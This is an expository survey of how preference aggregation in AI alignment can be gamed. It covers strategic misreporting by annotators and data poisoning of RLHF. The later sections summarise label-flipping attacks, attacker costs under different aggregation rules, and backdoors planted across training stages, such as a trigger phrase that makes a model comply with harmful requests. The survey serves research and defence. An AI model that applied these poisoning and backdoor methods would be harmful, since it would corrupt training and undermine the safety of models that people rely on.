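With only two options, a voter can't do better than vote for the one she prefers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this to find rules to which the theorem doesn't apply. They treat a system's work as a long list of queries, each with two possible answers, and assume that a person's overall utility is her average utility over the list. Everyone votes on every query. The developer can then use any rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen, as long as a unanimous answer always wins. A false vote can hurt the person who casts it but never help her, and it doesn't affect other queries.

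A simple version draws one annotator at random for each query and follows her choice. One extremist among 100 annotators then decides 1% of the answers, however strongly she claims to feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match or closely approach the expected utilities from this lottery, so the developer doesn't need a model for each person.

They also find that standard RLHF becomes strategyproof if the training queries resemble those in use and annotators always choose the response they prefer. Each person then gets the same expected utility from the trained model as from a rule that counts votes on each query. Ranking B last no longer helps, because the model also has to choose between B and C, and the false votes make it choose C more often. Ranking B last does help when the developer instead trains the model to produce the single highest-scoring response.

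The second condition is hard to meet. Someone who is unsure and honestly picks her favourite response 73% of the time has less influence than someone who picks it every time, so she could gain by hiding her doubts. A developer can remove this incentive by recording only which response each person prefers overall, but then loses the information about how much each person cares.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, drawing annotators at random delivers an arbitrarily small share of the best total welfare. This happens when a small group strongly prefers one answer and almost everyone else slightly prefers the other, much like the students who needed to hear about Pell Grants. The loss was limited on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The researchers fitted preferences to those choices and assumed that people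 had answered truthfully, so their results bear on how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses but don't show how many people would lie.

In the language-model data, from 2,387 annotators, the lottery, RLHF and a rule that maximised average utility each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose a minimum utility for each person, enforced by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Setting this minimum at the highest level that everyone can reach gives a maximin rule.

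With this protection, respondents can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose Dana and Eli disagree about two queries. Compared with a coin toss, Dana gains 1 if the first query is answered her way and 0.5 if the second is, and she loses the same amounts if they are answered Eli's way. For Eli, the values are 0.5 and 1. Maximin gives each of them the query they care about more, so both end up with a utility of 0.5. If Dana claims the second query is worth 1.5 to her, maximin still gives her the first query and also answers the second her way 20% of the time. Her real utility rises to 0.7, while Eli's falls to 0.1.

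### A median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a remedy of their own, the *pessimistic median* algorithm. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that is very likely to contain the weights she reported.
3. Pick one set of weights from every region and take the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks.
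4. Choose the policy whose lowest reward, over all these medians, is highest.

The last step is the pessimistic part. It discourages the policy from chasing a feature that looks good only because of an estimation error.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, lying would never pay. In practice, errors can change whether a median is positive or negative, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. For d features and N comparisons per annotator, the most that anyone can gain is, apart from logarithmic terms, at most proportional to:

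coverage × √(d/N)

Coverage is a number that grows when an annotator's comparisons give little information about some of the policies the developer could choose. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons, in the same mix, cuts the bound to a tenth.

If everyone is truthful, the paper's bound on the loss of average welfare has two parts. One is proportional to √(d/k), so it shrinks as the number of annotators, k, grows. The other is proportional to k√(d/N), so it grows with k unless each annotator also makes more comparisons, N. Keeping the second part constant while going from 10 annotators to 1,000 would require 10,000 times as many comparisons from each. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound is of little use for a large public if each person answers only a few questions.

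The guarantees also assume that the average features policies can produce fill a box (a hyperrectangle), so that the developer can set detail anywhere in its range without affecting the available range of warmth. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so an annotator who overstates a weight without changing its sign does not change the policy.

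Real features often conflict. A reply can't be very short and also contain five worked examples. When the assumption fails, an annotator can benefit from overstating a weight even under the median. In this new example, A and B have the same features as before, and a third annotator, Fay, joins Dana and Eli.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
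| Dana | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Eli | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fay | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Median, all honest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Median, Dana claims 1.0 for detail | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Eli and Fay both prefer A, which wins if everyone is honest. Dana gets B by exaggerating how much she values detail.

### When the median doesn't follow the mean

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their algorithm approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. Their argument depends on the median of the annotators' weights approaching the mean, which they assert in a lemma. The lemma assumes only that extreme weights are about as rare as in a bell curve, which is true of any weights within fixed limits.

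A skewed population shows that this isn't enough. If 30% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 70% give it 0, the mean is 0.3 and the median is 0. This gap stays the same however many annotators there are, whereas under the lemma it should shrink towards zero as their number grows. The proof wrongly assumes that an annotator's weight is unlikely to lie a given distance below the mean, when here 70% of the weights are 0.3 below it.

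The error can reverse the policy. Suppose the 70% slightly dislike the feature and give it −0.1, so the mean is 0.23 and the median is −0.1. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the policy that maximizes average welfare sets it to 1, for an average utility of 0.23. The median algorithm sets it to −1, for an average utility of −0.23. Recruiting more annotators makes this result more certain.

The convergence claim would hold with an extra condition, for example that the weights on each feature are spread symmetrically around their mean. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025 repeats the claim and mentions assumptions about coverage, but not symmetry. Procaccia and Shah show that even for symmetric populations, other truthful estimators are more accurate than the median for estimating the mean of a single quantity.

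The skewed case matters most to anyone who wants to protect minorities, because the median does not depend on how strongly the 30% say they feel. The same property makes the median resistant to exaggeration.

### Extreme proposals in mass deliberation

Respondents might also benefit from exaggerating before anyone makes a decision. In large online discussions, nobody can read everything, so the organisers show participants a few representative views. In *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that some ways of choosing those views reward extreme proposals. They support this with worked examples, not data from real discussions.

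In the main example, 27 people each state an ideal room temperature. Their answers are the whole numbers from 11 to 19°C, from 21 to 29°C and from 31 to 39°C. The system shows three representative temperatures, chosen to minimise the sum of squared distances from each answer to its nearest representative. The table shows what happens when the person who wants 32°C gives a different answer.

| Her answer | Squared distances | Absolute distances |
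|---|---|---|
| 32°C (honest) | 15, 25, 35 | 15, 25, 35 |
| 54°C | 15, 25.6, 38.25 | 15, 25, 36 |
| 55°C | 17.86, 32.75, 55 | 15, 25, 36 |

Her answer of 55°C is so far from the others that it gets its own representative. The other 26 people share the remaining two, one of which is at 32.75°C, close to what she really wants. That representative also looks like the middle of the debate, so people drawn towards the apparent centre may move in her direction.

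The lie fails at 54°C, but she doesn't need to know the exact threshold, because any higher number would also get its own representative. A form that accepted nothing above 50°C would have stopped this lie. Minimising absolute distances instead of squared ones would also have stopped it. Behrens and colleagues suggest this as a less vulnerable method, but they only conjecture that it helps in general. Another possible remedy is to show how many people each representative stands for (here 14, 12 and 1), but Behrens and colleagues leave open whether participants would pay attention to those numbers.

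Behrens and colleagues suspect that human moderators and language models could create the same incentive when they summarise a discussion. A summariser trying to cover the full range of opinion may give one unusual proposal as much space as a view that hundreds of people share, and participants could learn that extreme proposals get noticed. They suggest that this might push a discussion towards ever more extreme positions, but say that confirming it would take a fuller model. As one way to avoid the problem, they recommend the approach of LiquidFeedback, a discussion platform they have written a book about, which ranks proposals by who supports them, regardless of content.

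## Poisoning with fabricated respondents and labels

A real respondent who exaggerates can distort only her own answers. An attacker can also invent respondents, change the labels on other people's comparisons, or choose which responses annotators see. This is *data poisoning*, the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. How much data an attacker must insert or alter depends heavily on the aggregation rule.

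### What an attacker controls

An attacker can enter at several stages.

| Stage | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Value survey | invented respondents and their ratings |
| Grouping | the group that those respondents join or claim to belong to |
| Reward model | which response an annotator marks as better, or which responses annotators compare |
| Policy training | example answers the model imitates, or comparisons that train it directly |

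In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious annotator the most realistic threat to preference data. This annotator chooses the labels but can't change the prompts or responses. Other studies let the attacker add new comparisons or replace whole records.

Researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker. Kusaka and colleagues, for example, assume one who can see the full labelled dataset. An attacker on a value survey may need to know much less. Knowing the size of the lead helps an attacker overturn a mean, because it determines how many respondents to invent. Under maximin, an attacker can often veto an option knowing only which one to reject.

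### How many fabricated respondents each rule withstands

Suppose 1,000 honest people each rate option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.5. An attacker who wants B adds fabricated respondents who rate A at 0 and B at 1. A's total lead is 100 points and each fabricated respondent cuts it by one, so the mean rule switches to B after 101. Individual maximin switches to B after one, because A's lowest rating falls to 0 while B's stays at 0.5.

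For group maximin, suppose the honest people form groups of 900, 90 and 10, and the attacker adds k fabricated respondents to the smallest. That group's average for A is then 6/(10 + k), which falls below 0.5 when k is 3. In general, the attacker needs slightly more than one fabricated respondent for every five honest members of the smallest group. The median of A's ratings stays at 0.6 until there are as many fabricated respondents as honest ones.

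| Rule | Needed against 1,000 honest people | Needed against 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101 | 100,001 |
| Individual maximin | 1 | 1 |
| Group maximin, smallest group of 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A larger survey therefore protects the mean and the median, but it protects group maximin only if the smallest group grows too. The expert-built survey agent described earlier cost $6.23 per survey. At that price, attacking a survey of 1,000 people would cost about $6 under individual maximin, $19 under group maximin, $629 under the mean and $6,230 under the median. A check that stops nine out of ten fabricated respondents would raise each cost about tenfold, but the attack under individual maximin would still cost only around $62.

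The median's figure is a best case because everyone in the example agrees, and the median is much less stable when opinion is split. If 501 people rate A at 1, 499 rate it at 0.2, and everybody rates B at 0.5, overturning A's lead still takes 101 fabricated respondents under the mean but only three under the median.

Maximin does better than the mean against an attacker who can only copy answers that honest people have already given. Suppose 999 people rate A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and one person rates A at 0.55 and B at 0.9. Adding 285 copies of that person's ratings makes B win under the mean. Under maximin, A would still win after a million copies, because they don't change either option's lowest rating. However, a single extreme answer can change the result under maximin, while the mean on a bounded scale resists it.

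*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) finds a similar resistance to duplicates in outsourced computing, where several machines do the same job and some are dishonest. In its model, adding more dishonest machines doesn't change the equilibrium. But the attackers earn money when the system accepts their results, which discourages wildly wrong answers. A value survey lacks this deterrent because it has to accept extreme opinions.

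An experiment in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), on hospitals that train a shared model, supports the comparison between the mean and the median. Fake participants submitted noise as their contributions. When the system averaged all contributions, the model's accuracy was 0.826 with 17% fakes and 0.568 with 33%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median and two other robust rules failed when half of the participants were fake. This is a harsher test of the mean than a rating scale would be, because one contribution could be much larger than another.

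The same experiment shows that giving less weight to participants who resemble each other can help attackers. When each fake added its own random noise, the fakes looked less alike than the honest hospitals, whose contributions reflected the same medical patterns. Five fakes started with about a third of the total weight and eventually had all of it. In a value survey, people who honestly agree would also look like duplicates. An and Du describe the same kind of adaptation in content moderation, where users change their posts to get past a filter.

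### Flipping labels on comparisons

An attacker on preference training usually wants to change how the model behaves, and the cost is the number of comparisons this takes. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) defines the problem for an attacker who adds comparisons to honest ones. The attacker looks for the smallest number of additions that satisfies:

(distance between the trained policy and the target policy)² ≤ ε

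A smaller ε requires a closer match to the attacker's target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that poisoning comparisons is harder than poisoning numerical rewards, because a comparison affects the policy less directly and less predictably. An attacker who can only flip labels is also limited to the pairs the developer chose.

RLHFPoison, an early attack of this kind from 2023, flips selected labels so that a language model writes longer answers but otherwise behaves much the same. Kusaka and colleagues start from this attack and ask how many of the flips are necessary.

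If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the labels affect the fit only through one total per feature. For example, if length is the only feature, flipping one label on a pair whose responses differ by 100 words has the same effect as flipping ten labels on pairs that differ by 10 words. An attacker can therefore replace many flips with a few. With thousands of features, the replacement has to match thousands of totals, so it helps only when comparisons greatly outnumber features. In tests on artificial data, it reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

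Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to the reward model never makes a given target easier to reach, provided the features stay fixed during training. A developer can therefore make this attack harder by replacing the model with one that has more features, although the proof doesn't cover the usual case, in which training also changes the features.

The method was tested on three language models trained directly on comparisons. RLHFPoison first flipped 5% of the labels, and the method then searched for a smaller set of flips. The table shows how much longer the poisoned models' answers were than those of models trained on the original labels.

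| Dataset and model | Extra length with 5% flipped | Share flipped after reduction | Extra length after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |

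The reduction in label flips was larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. However, the attack lost half its effect on the smallest model on HH-RLHF. On a third dataset with only 3,820 comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of flips at all. Even after the reduction, the attacker had to flip at least 5,600 labels on HH-RLHF, far more than one careless annotator would get wrong.

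The effects are still large for such small shares of the data. Flipping 5% of the labels on any one pair changes the observed preference by at most five percentage points. But the attack concentrated its flips on labels that favoured length, and training pushed the models in that direction across all prompts. Limiting each respondent's influence on an average doesn't limit her influence on the finished model to the same degree.

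### Poison in more than one training stage

A developer may collect example answers from one source and comparisons from another, so different attackers could poison each. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested the effect of poisoning both training stages. They planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen phrase. Their phrase made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

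The first stage taught the model to imitate example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The second stage trained it directly on comparisons. The next table gives results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons flipped | Harmful answers when the phrase appeared |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
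| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Honest comparisons removed the visible effect of poisoned examples, but a few poisoned comparisons could reactivate it. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a total of 1.5% poisoning between the stages works better than putting it all in the comparisons. The percentages refer to different datasets, so the two attacks may not use the same number of poisoned records. The 0.5% of refusals is only about 22 examples.

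Training through a separate reward model was harder to poison. Flipping 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect on its own, and neither did training on poisoned refusals followed by honest comparisons. Combining the two kinds of poisoning often worked in the larger models, but the smallest was resistant. Separating the two poisoned stages with a round of direct training on honest comparisons largely suppressed the backdoor.

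Even a carefully chosen aggregation rule covers only the reports it receives, so it can't limit the influence of someone who writes example answers for an earlier stage. Sanderson and colleagues note that some training methods avoid poisoned preferences by scoring answers with fixed, checkable rules. That works for mathematics problems, but it gives the developer no information about what people value.

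### When almost everyone agrees

Reward models can be unusually sensitive to a few labels when nearly everyone prefers the same response. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, trace this to how the Bradley-Terry formula fills in comparisons that nobody made. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the model calculates the missing pair by multiplying odds:

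odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Suppose that 2 out of 100 annotators prefer B to C, which gives odds of 2/98, and 99 out of 100 prefer A to B, which gives odds of 99. Multiplying the two odds predicts odds of about 2 for A over C, or a probability of 67%. If one annotator switches from A to B, leaving 98 who prefer A, the odds for that pair fall to 49 and the predicted probability of A over C falls to 50%, so one label out of 100 has moved the prediction for a different pair by 17 percentage points.

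Xu and Kankanhalli give a more extreme example in which the preference for A over B falls from 0.9999 to 0.9801. They report that the prediction for A over C falls from about 0.96 to 0.50, but their formula gives a starting value of 0.995, so the drop is larger than they say.

The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third, and left out comparisons between the first and the third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. But some of these jumps happened where the theory doesn't predict them, and the researchers suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training contributed.

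An attacker could exploit this sensitivity with very few labels, although the experiment didn't include an attacker. Developers can reduce the sensitivity by weakening near-certain preferences before fitting, but this records strong agreement less accurately. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that models of rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive, but such rankings cost more to collect.

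The problem may be worse in a method that fits a separate reward model to each group. The members of a group of ten will often all agree by chance, and adding one fabricated member who disagrees then lowers the estimated preference from 100% to 91%.

### Adding responses instead of respondents

An attacker can also change the result without giving false answers, by adding near-copies of a response to the set that annotators compare. In the earlier Borda example, rewordings of an unpopular response helped one popular response beat another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that duplicates can arise by accident or through manipulation, for example when paid workers choose their own questions for a chatbot. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model isn't robust to these duplicates, even if the developer has enough data to know every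 pair's true win rate.

Their remedy weights each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response, so close copies divide one region between them. In the Borda example, this would make nine rewordings count roughly as one, and the share of annotators that A needs to win would fall back from ten elevenths to about two thirds.

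*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* describes a synthetic test in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest reward for the original descriptions, but art came first after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, each topic's reward stayed roughly the same. The test shows that near-duplicates can change which topic comes first, but Procaccia and colleagues say it can't show how common this is in real training data.

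The weights protect against many copies of one response but, much like maximin, favour an isolated one. In an example with three responses at corners of a square, the two at opposite corners each have a weight of 0.375. When a new response is added close to one of these, the new response gets a weight of 0.395 and its neighbour's falls to 0.025, because the new response borders more empty space. An attacker could therefore try to gain weight by submitting one very unusual response. Procaccia and colleagues did not test this, and they suggest trying other weighting schemes.

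### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding honest respondents to an average always dilutes a fixed number of fabricated ones, but adding clean data to a model's training set can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on poisoned examples that had little effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with clean examples.

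In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. This reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to about 5%, but a model trained on the combined data answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

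The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model solely on examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Given the same instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. When four fifths of the training examples were clean ones without the instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction it was 4.5%, close to the rate before training.

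Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data helps the model work out what to associate with the unusual behaviour. In the poisoned lists, "Michael" and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them matters. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the behaviour that the model learns to show in response to the name:

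L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists changing what the model associates with the task and with the name. With the paper's values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. The researchers chose these values to illustrate the pattern, so the agreement with the experiment is weak evidence for the explanation.

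The effect occurs only under fairly narrow conditions. The poisoned examples need a recognisable feature that the clean ones lack, and there must be enough of them (about 500 in the German test). The effect is strongest when the clean data closely resembles the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Extra training time doesn't explain the result, since training on the poison alone for equally long had no effect.

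Clarke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clean data either weakened the effect of poisoned data or made no difference. In one study, about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data there was. The number of poisoned records can therefore matter more than their share, as it does under maximin.

The finding concerns what a model infers from its data about new situations, so it doesn't contradict the arithmetic of averages. It may matter for systems that adapt to different groups. Suppose a developer includes each respondent's country in the prompt, and an attacker fabricates respondents from one country. The contrast with honest answers from other countries could teach the model to link the false views to that country. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't combine anyone's values. Clarke and colleagues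 suggest removing features that identify where data came from, but a developer who wants to protect particular groups may need them.

### Poisoning a rule that protects groups

RLHFPoison, its reduced version and the backdoors of Sanderson and colleagues all targeted language models trained on pooled data, so none of these experiments tested an egalitarian rule. No published experiment appears to have tested fabricated annotators against MaxMin-RLHF or any other form of group maximin.

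The closest result is theoretical and concerns *classifiers*, models that sort cases into categories. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, assume that an attacker who knows the training method and the data can replace a randomly chosen share α of the records. If a group makes up a share r of the honest data, the attacker can change the rate at which a fixed classifier appears to accept its members by at most:

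α / ((1 − α) × r + α)

With 1% of the records poisoned, the limit is 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the data, 9 for a group of 10% and 50 for a group of 1%. The limit is the largest share of the group that the attacker can fabricate, so it also applies to the group's average utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Group maximin depends on these averages.

The damage depends on the fairness rule. If the rule requires equal acceptance rates for all groups, Blum and colleagues prove that a developer who allows some randomness loses accuracy at most in proportion to the poisoned share, α. If it requires equal acceptance rates among people who should be accepted, the loss can grow with √α. Some stricter rules can fail completely when a group is no larger than the poisoned share. The attacker copies each of the group's records with the opposite label, so no classifier can do better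 than a coin toss for that group. A rule that requires equal error rates across groups, both among people who should be accepted and among those who shouldn't, then forces the same performance on everyone else.

Blum and colleagues add a brief, informal argument about minimising the error of the worst-served group, the closest of these rules to group maximin. If a group is about as small as the poisoned share of the data, an attacker can always keep that group's error high, so the developer can't come close to the best result on honest data.

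The same attack could plausibly work on group maximin for language models. Suppose a group supplies 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, and an attacker adds 1,000 that contradict them under the same group label. The group's reward model would learn no preference between the responses, so the group could block any change to the starting model, just as the random clickers described earlier could. Clustering by answers might prevent this by putting the attacker's annotators in a separate group, but that group could then become the worst-off group.

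*Fairis* (2026) argues that in collaborative learning, where several organisations train a model together, an attacker can exploit an aggregation rule designed for fairness. Most earlier work had treated fairness and resistance to attack separately, and *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) found only one study that examined both.

The survey also warns that attackers may target minorities, so that a model serves them badly while its overall accuracy stays high. The one study it found proposes selecting participants who are both honest and from a minority, partly by how much their data improves the model's representation of minority groups. To measure that improvement, a developer would need some minority data that the attacker hasn't corrupted.

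## Rules that cap each respondent's influence

A developer who can't identify every fabricated respondent can still limit how much any one report counts. The limit applies to honest people too, so these rules also restrict the influence of a small, sincere minority. The rules differ in how large a group must be to affect the result.

### Trimming both ends

The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the reports from each end and averages the rest. With 100 reports and 5% trimming, the developer drops the five lowest and the five highest. In the earlier survey, where 99 people answered 2, 3 or 4 and one answered 10, the trimmed mean is 3.01, the same as if the outlier had answered 4.

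A trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest of 100 ratings can exclude up to five liars at the top of the scale, but it can exclude sincere people in the same way. Suppose 96 people rate the importance of image descriptions at 3 out of 10, and four blind users rate it at 10. The mean is 3.28, but the trimmed mean is 3, the same as if the blind users had not answered. With six blind users among the 100, the trimmed mean would rise to only 3.08, because it would still drop five of their ratings.

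Large groups can also lose influence if their reports are unusual. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested the median, the trimmed mean and similar rules on hospitals that train a shared model by sending proposed changes to a central server. The rules gave the least influence to whichever honest hospital proposed the least typical changes. In the heart-disease data this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the records, but in two other datasets larger institutions tended to lose influence.

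Trimming works best when honest people agree. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) gives a limit on how far a family of robust rules, including the trimmed mean, can land from the honest average. That limit grows with the variance of the honest reports. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows how trimming can fail when the variance is large. Its auditors pool evidence from several sources on whether a system treats two groups equally. In one test, adversaries successfully manipulated the trimmed mean in 47% of runs, even with the trimming share that worked best in hindsight. In another test, without adversaries, false verdicts of "fair" rose from 20% to 35% as the trimming share grew.

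### Whether trimming discourages exaggeration

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) prove in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* that trimming mostly fails to keep people honest, despite its reputation for doing so because an extreme report will probably be dropped. Unless the rule trims everything except the median, in an equilibrium where no group of people could all gain by changing their reports together, everyone whose ideal lies above the result reports the top of the scale, and everyone whose ideal lies below it reports the bottom.

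Suppose five people's ideal points on a scale from 0 to 10 are 2, 3, 9, 9 and 9.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Result at equilibrium | Worst-off person's distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.4 | 6 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Drop highest and lowest | 7 | 6.67 | 4.67 | 3.07 |
| Median | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2.6 |

The last two columns refer to the equilibrium. Dropping the highest and lowest reports removes one false 0 and one false 10, which leaves 0, 10 and 10. More trimming moves the result closer to what the majority wants and further from the person who wants 2. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming improves the average payoff. In this example, it also makes the worst-off person worse off.

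The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment with groups of five. As predicted, more trimming moved the results towards the median person's ideal. Under heavier trimming, people with extreme ideals reported values somewhat closer to their true ideals, but they still misreported.

Evidence from real competitions is more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 judges' scores in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event scored out of 100. Before the 2018/19 season, every score counted, and judges gave athletes from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. After officials began dropping the highest and lowest scores, the differences fell to −0.10 and 0.21. In more careful comparisons, the favouritism also became mostly insignificant.

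Official results show which scores were dropped, so a judge who keeps giving extreme scores risks her reputation and perhaps future work. Anonymous survey respondents lack this reason for restraint, so the laboratory result is probably a better guide to how they would behave.

### Averaging the worst-off share

A developer can also score each option by the average utility of the worst-off share, as described earlier. In the example with 100 people, the majority rates A, B and C at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and outliers rate them at 0, 0 and 1. These are the averages of the ten lowest ratings:

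| Outliers among the 100 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

One false report is no longer enough to change the choice. It now takes eight, compared with 38 under the mean rule. Because the rule caps each person's weight, one report can move an option's score at most ten times as far as it could under the mean rule. This limit shrinks as the survey grows, unlike under maximin, falling from a tenth of the scale with 100 people to a thousandth with 10,000.

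Four people who sincerely find A intolerable would lower its score from 0.8 to 0.48, and A would still win. They have ten times their usual weight, which may be too little if A would ruin their lives. Ratings outside the worst-off share also don't affect the score, so an option that 10% of people rate at 0 gets the same score as one that 30% rate at 0.

Soma and colleagues, who suggest this kind of average for groups, also describe a broader family of rules. These rules sort the losses from worst to best and weight them by rank, never giving a smaller loss more weight than a larger one. Putting all the weight on the worst loss gives the maximin rule, and weights that fall steeply enough give leximin. The largest weight limits how much any one person or group can affect the result, so a developer could set that weight directly, at 2% for example.

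### A median with a cap

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) set a fixed limit, L, on how far one person can move a result. They point out that most items on a large platform get few ratings, and perhaps none from an honest person. The ordinary median offers no protection for these items, because a single rating determines it.

Their *quadratically regularised median* is the number z that minimises:

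z²/(2L) + sum over respondents of |z − their report|

The first term pulls the result towards 0, the default score for an item that nobody has rated. Each respondent pulls it towards her own report with a strength of 1, at any distance. Unless the result coincides with somebody's report, the pulls balance when:

z/L = (number of reports above z) − (number of reports below z)

One person can't move the result by more than L. Let g(z) be z/L plus the number of reports below z minus the number above it. The result is where g changes from negative to positive. Since g rises by at least 1 whenever z rises by L, g is greater than 1 at every point more than L above the result. Adding a respondent changes g by at most 1 at any point, so g stays positive at those points and the new result can't be at any of them. The same argument rules out points more than L below the old result.

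With L = 0.1, ten people who all report 3 can move an unrated item only from 0 to 1, and reporting 1,000 wouldn't get them any further. It takes 30 people to reach 3. The cap also removes the median's instability when opinion is split. In the earlier survey where one changed answer moved the median from 0 to 10, the regularised median moves only from 4.9 to 5.1 if the default is 5 and L is 0.1. (Replacing a report can move it by up to 2L, because it removes one person's pull and adds another's.)

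The cap limits honest people in the same way. If only ten people rate an output, all of them blind users who give it −3, its score is −1. With many ratings, the rule behaves like an ordinary median, so 300 people who give −3 don't change the score if 700 others give 0.

### People who rate few items on different scales

Allouah and colleagues also deal with people who rate different items and use the rating scale differently. Suppose two people agree about four items, W, X, Y and Z. One rates W, X and Y at −3, −2 and 0, and the other rates X, Y and Z at 0, 4 and 6. If each person's ratings are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the first person's become 0, 1/3 and 1 and the second's become 0, 2/3 and 1, so the two still seem to disagree about X and Y.

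The researchers' algorithm, Mehestan, compares people on the items they have both rated:

1. Scale each person's ratings from 0 to 1.
2. Compare the gaps between shared items, and stretch or shrink each person's ratings to match other people's. Here both people put a gap of 2/3 between X and Y, so neither set needs stretching.
3. Shift each person's ratings up or down to match. Here the second set needs to be 1/3 higher relative to the first, which puts the four items at 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3.
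4. Take the regularised median for each item.

An attacker could try to distort other people's scales in the middle steps, so the algorithm combines the suggested adjustments with a capped average. It uses a limit of L/7 at each stage to keep one person's total effect on an item within L.

If everyone has the same underlying preferences, and any two people have rated at least two of the same items differently, Mehestan provably recovers those preferences once each item has more than this many ratings:

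(8/L) × (largest gap between items / smallest gap)²

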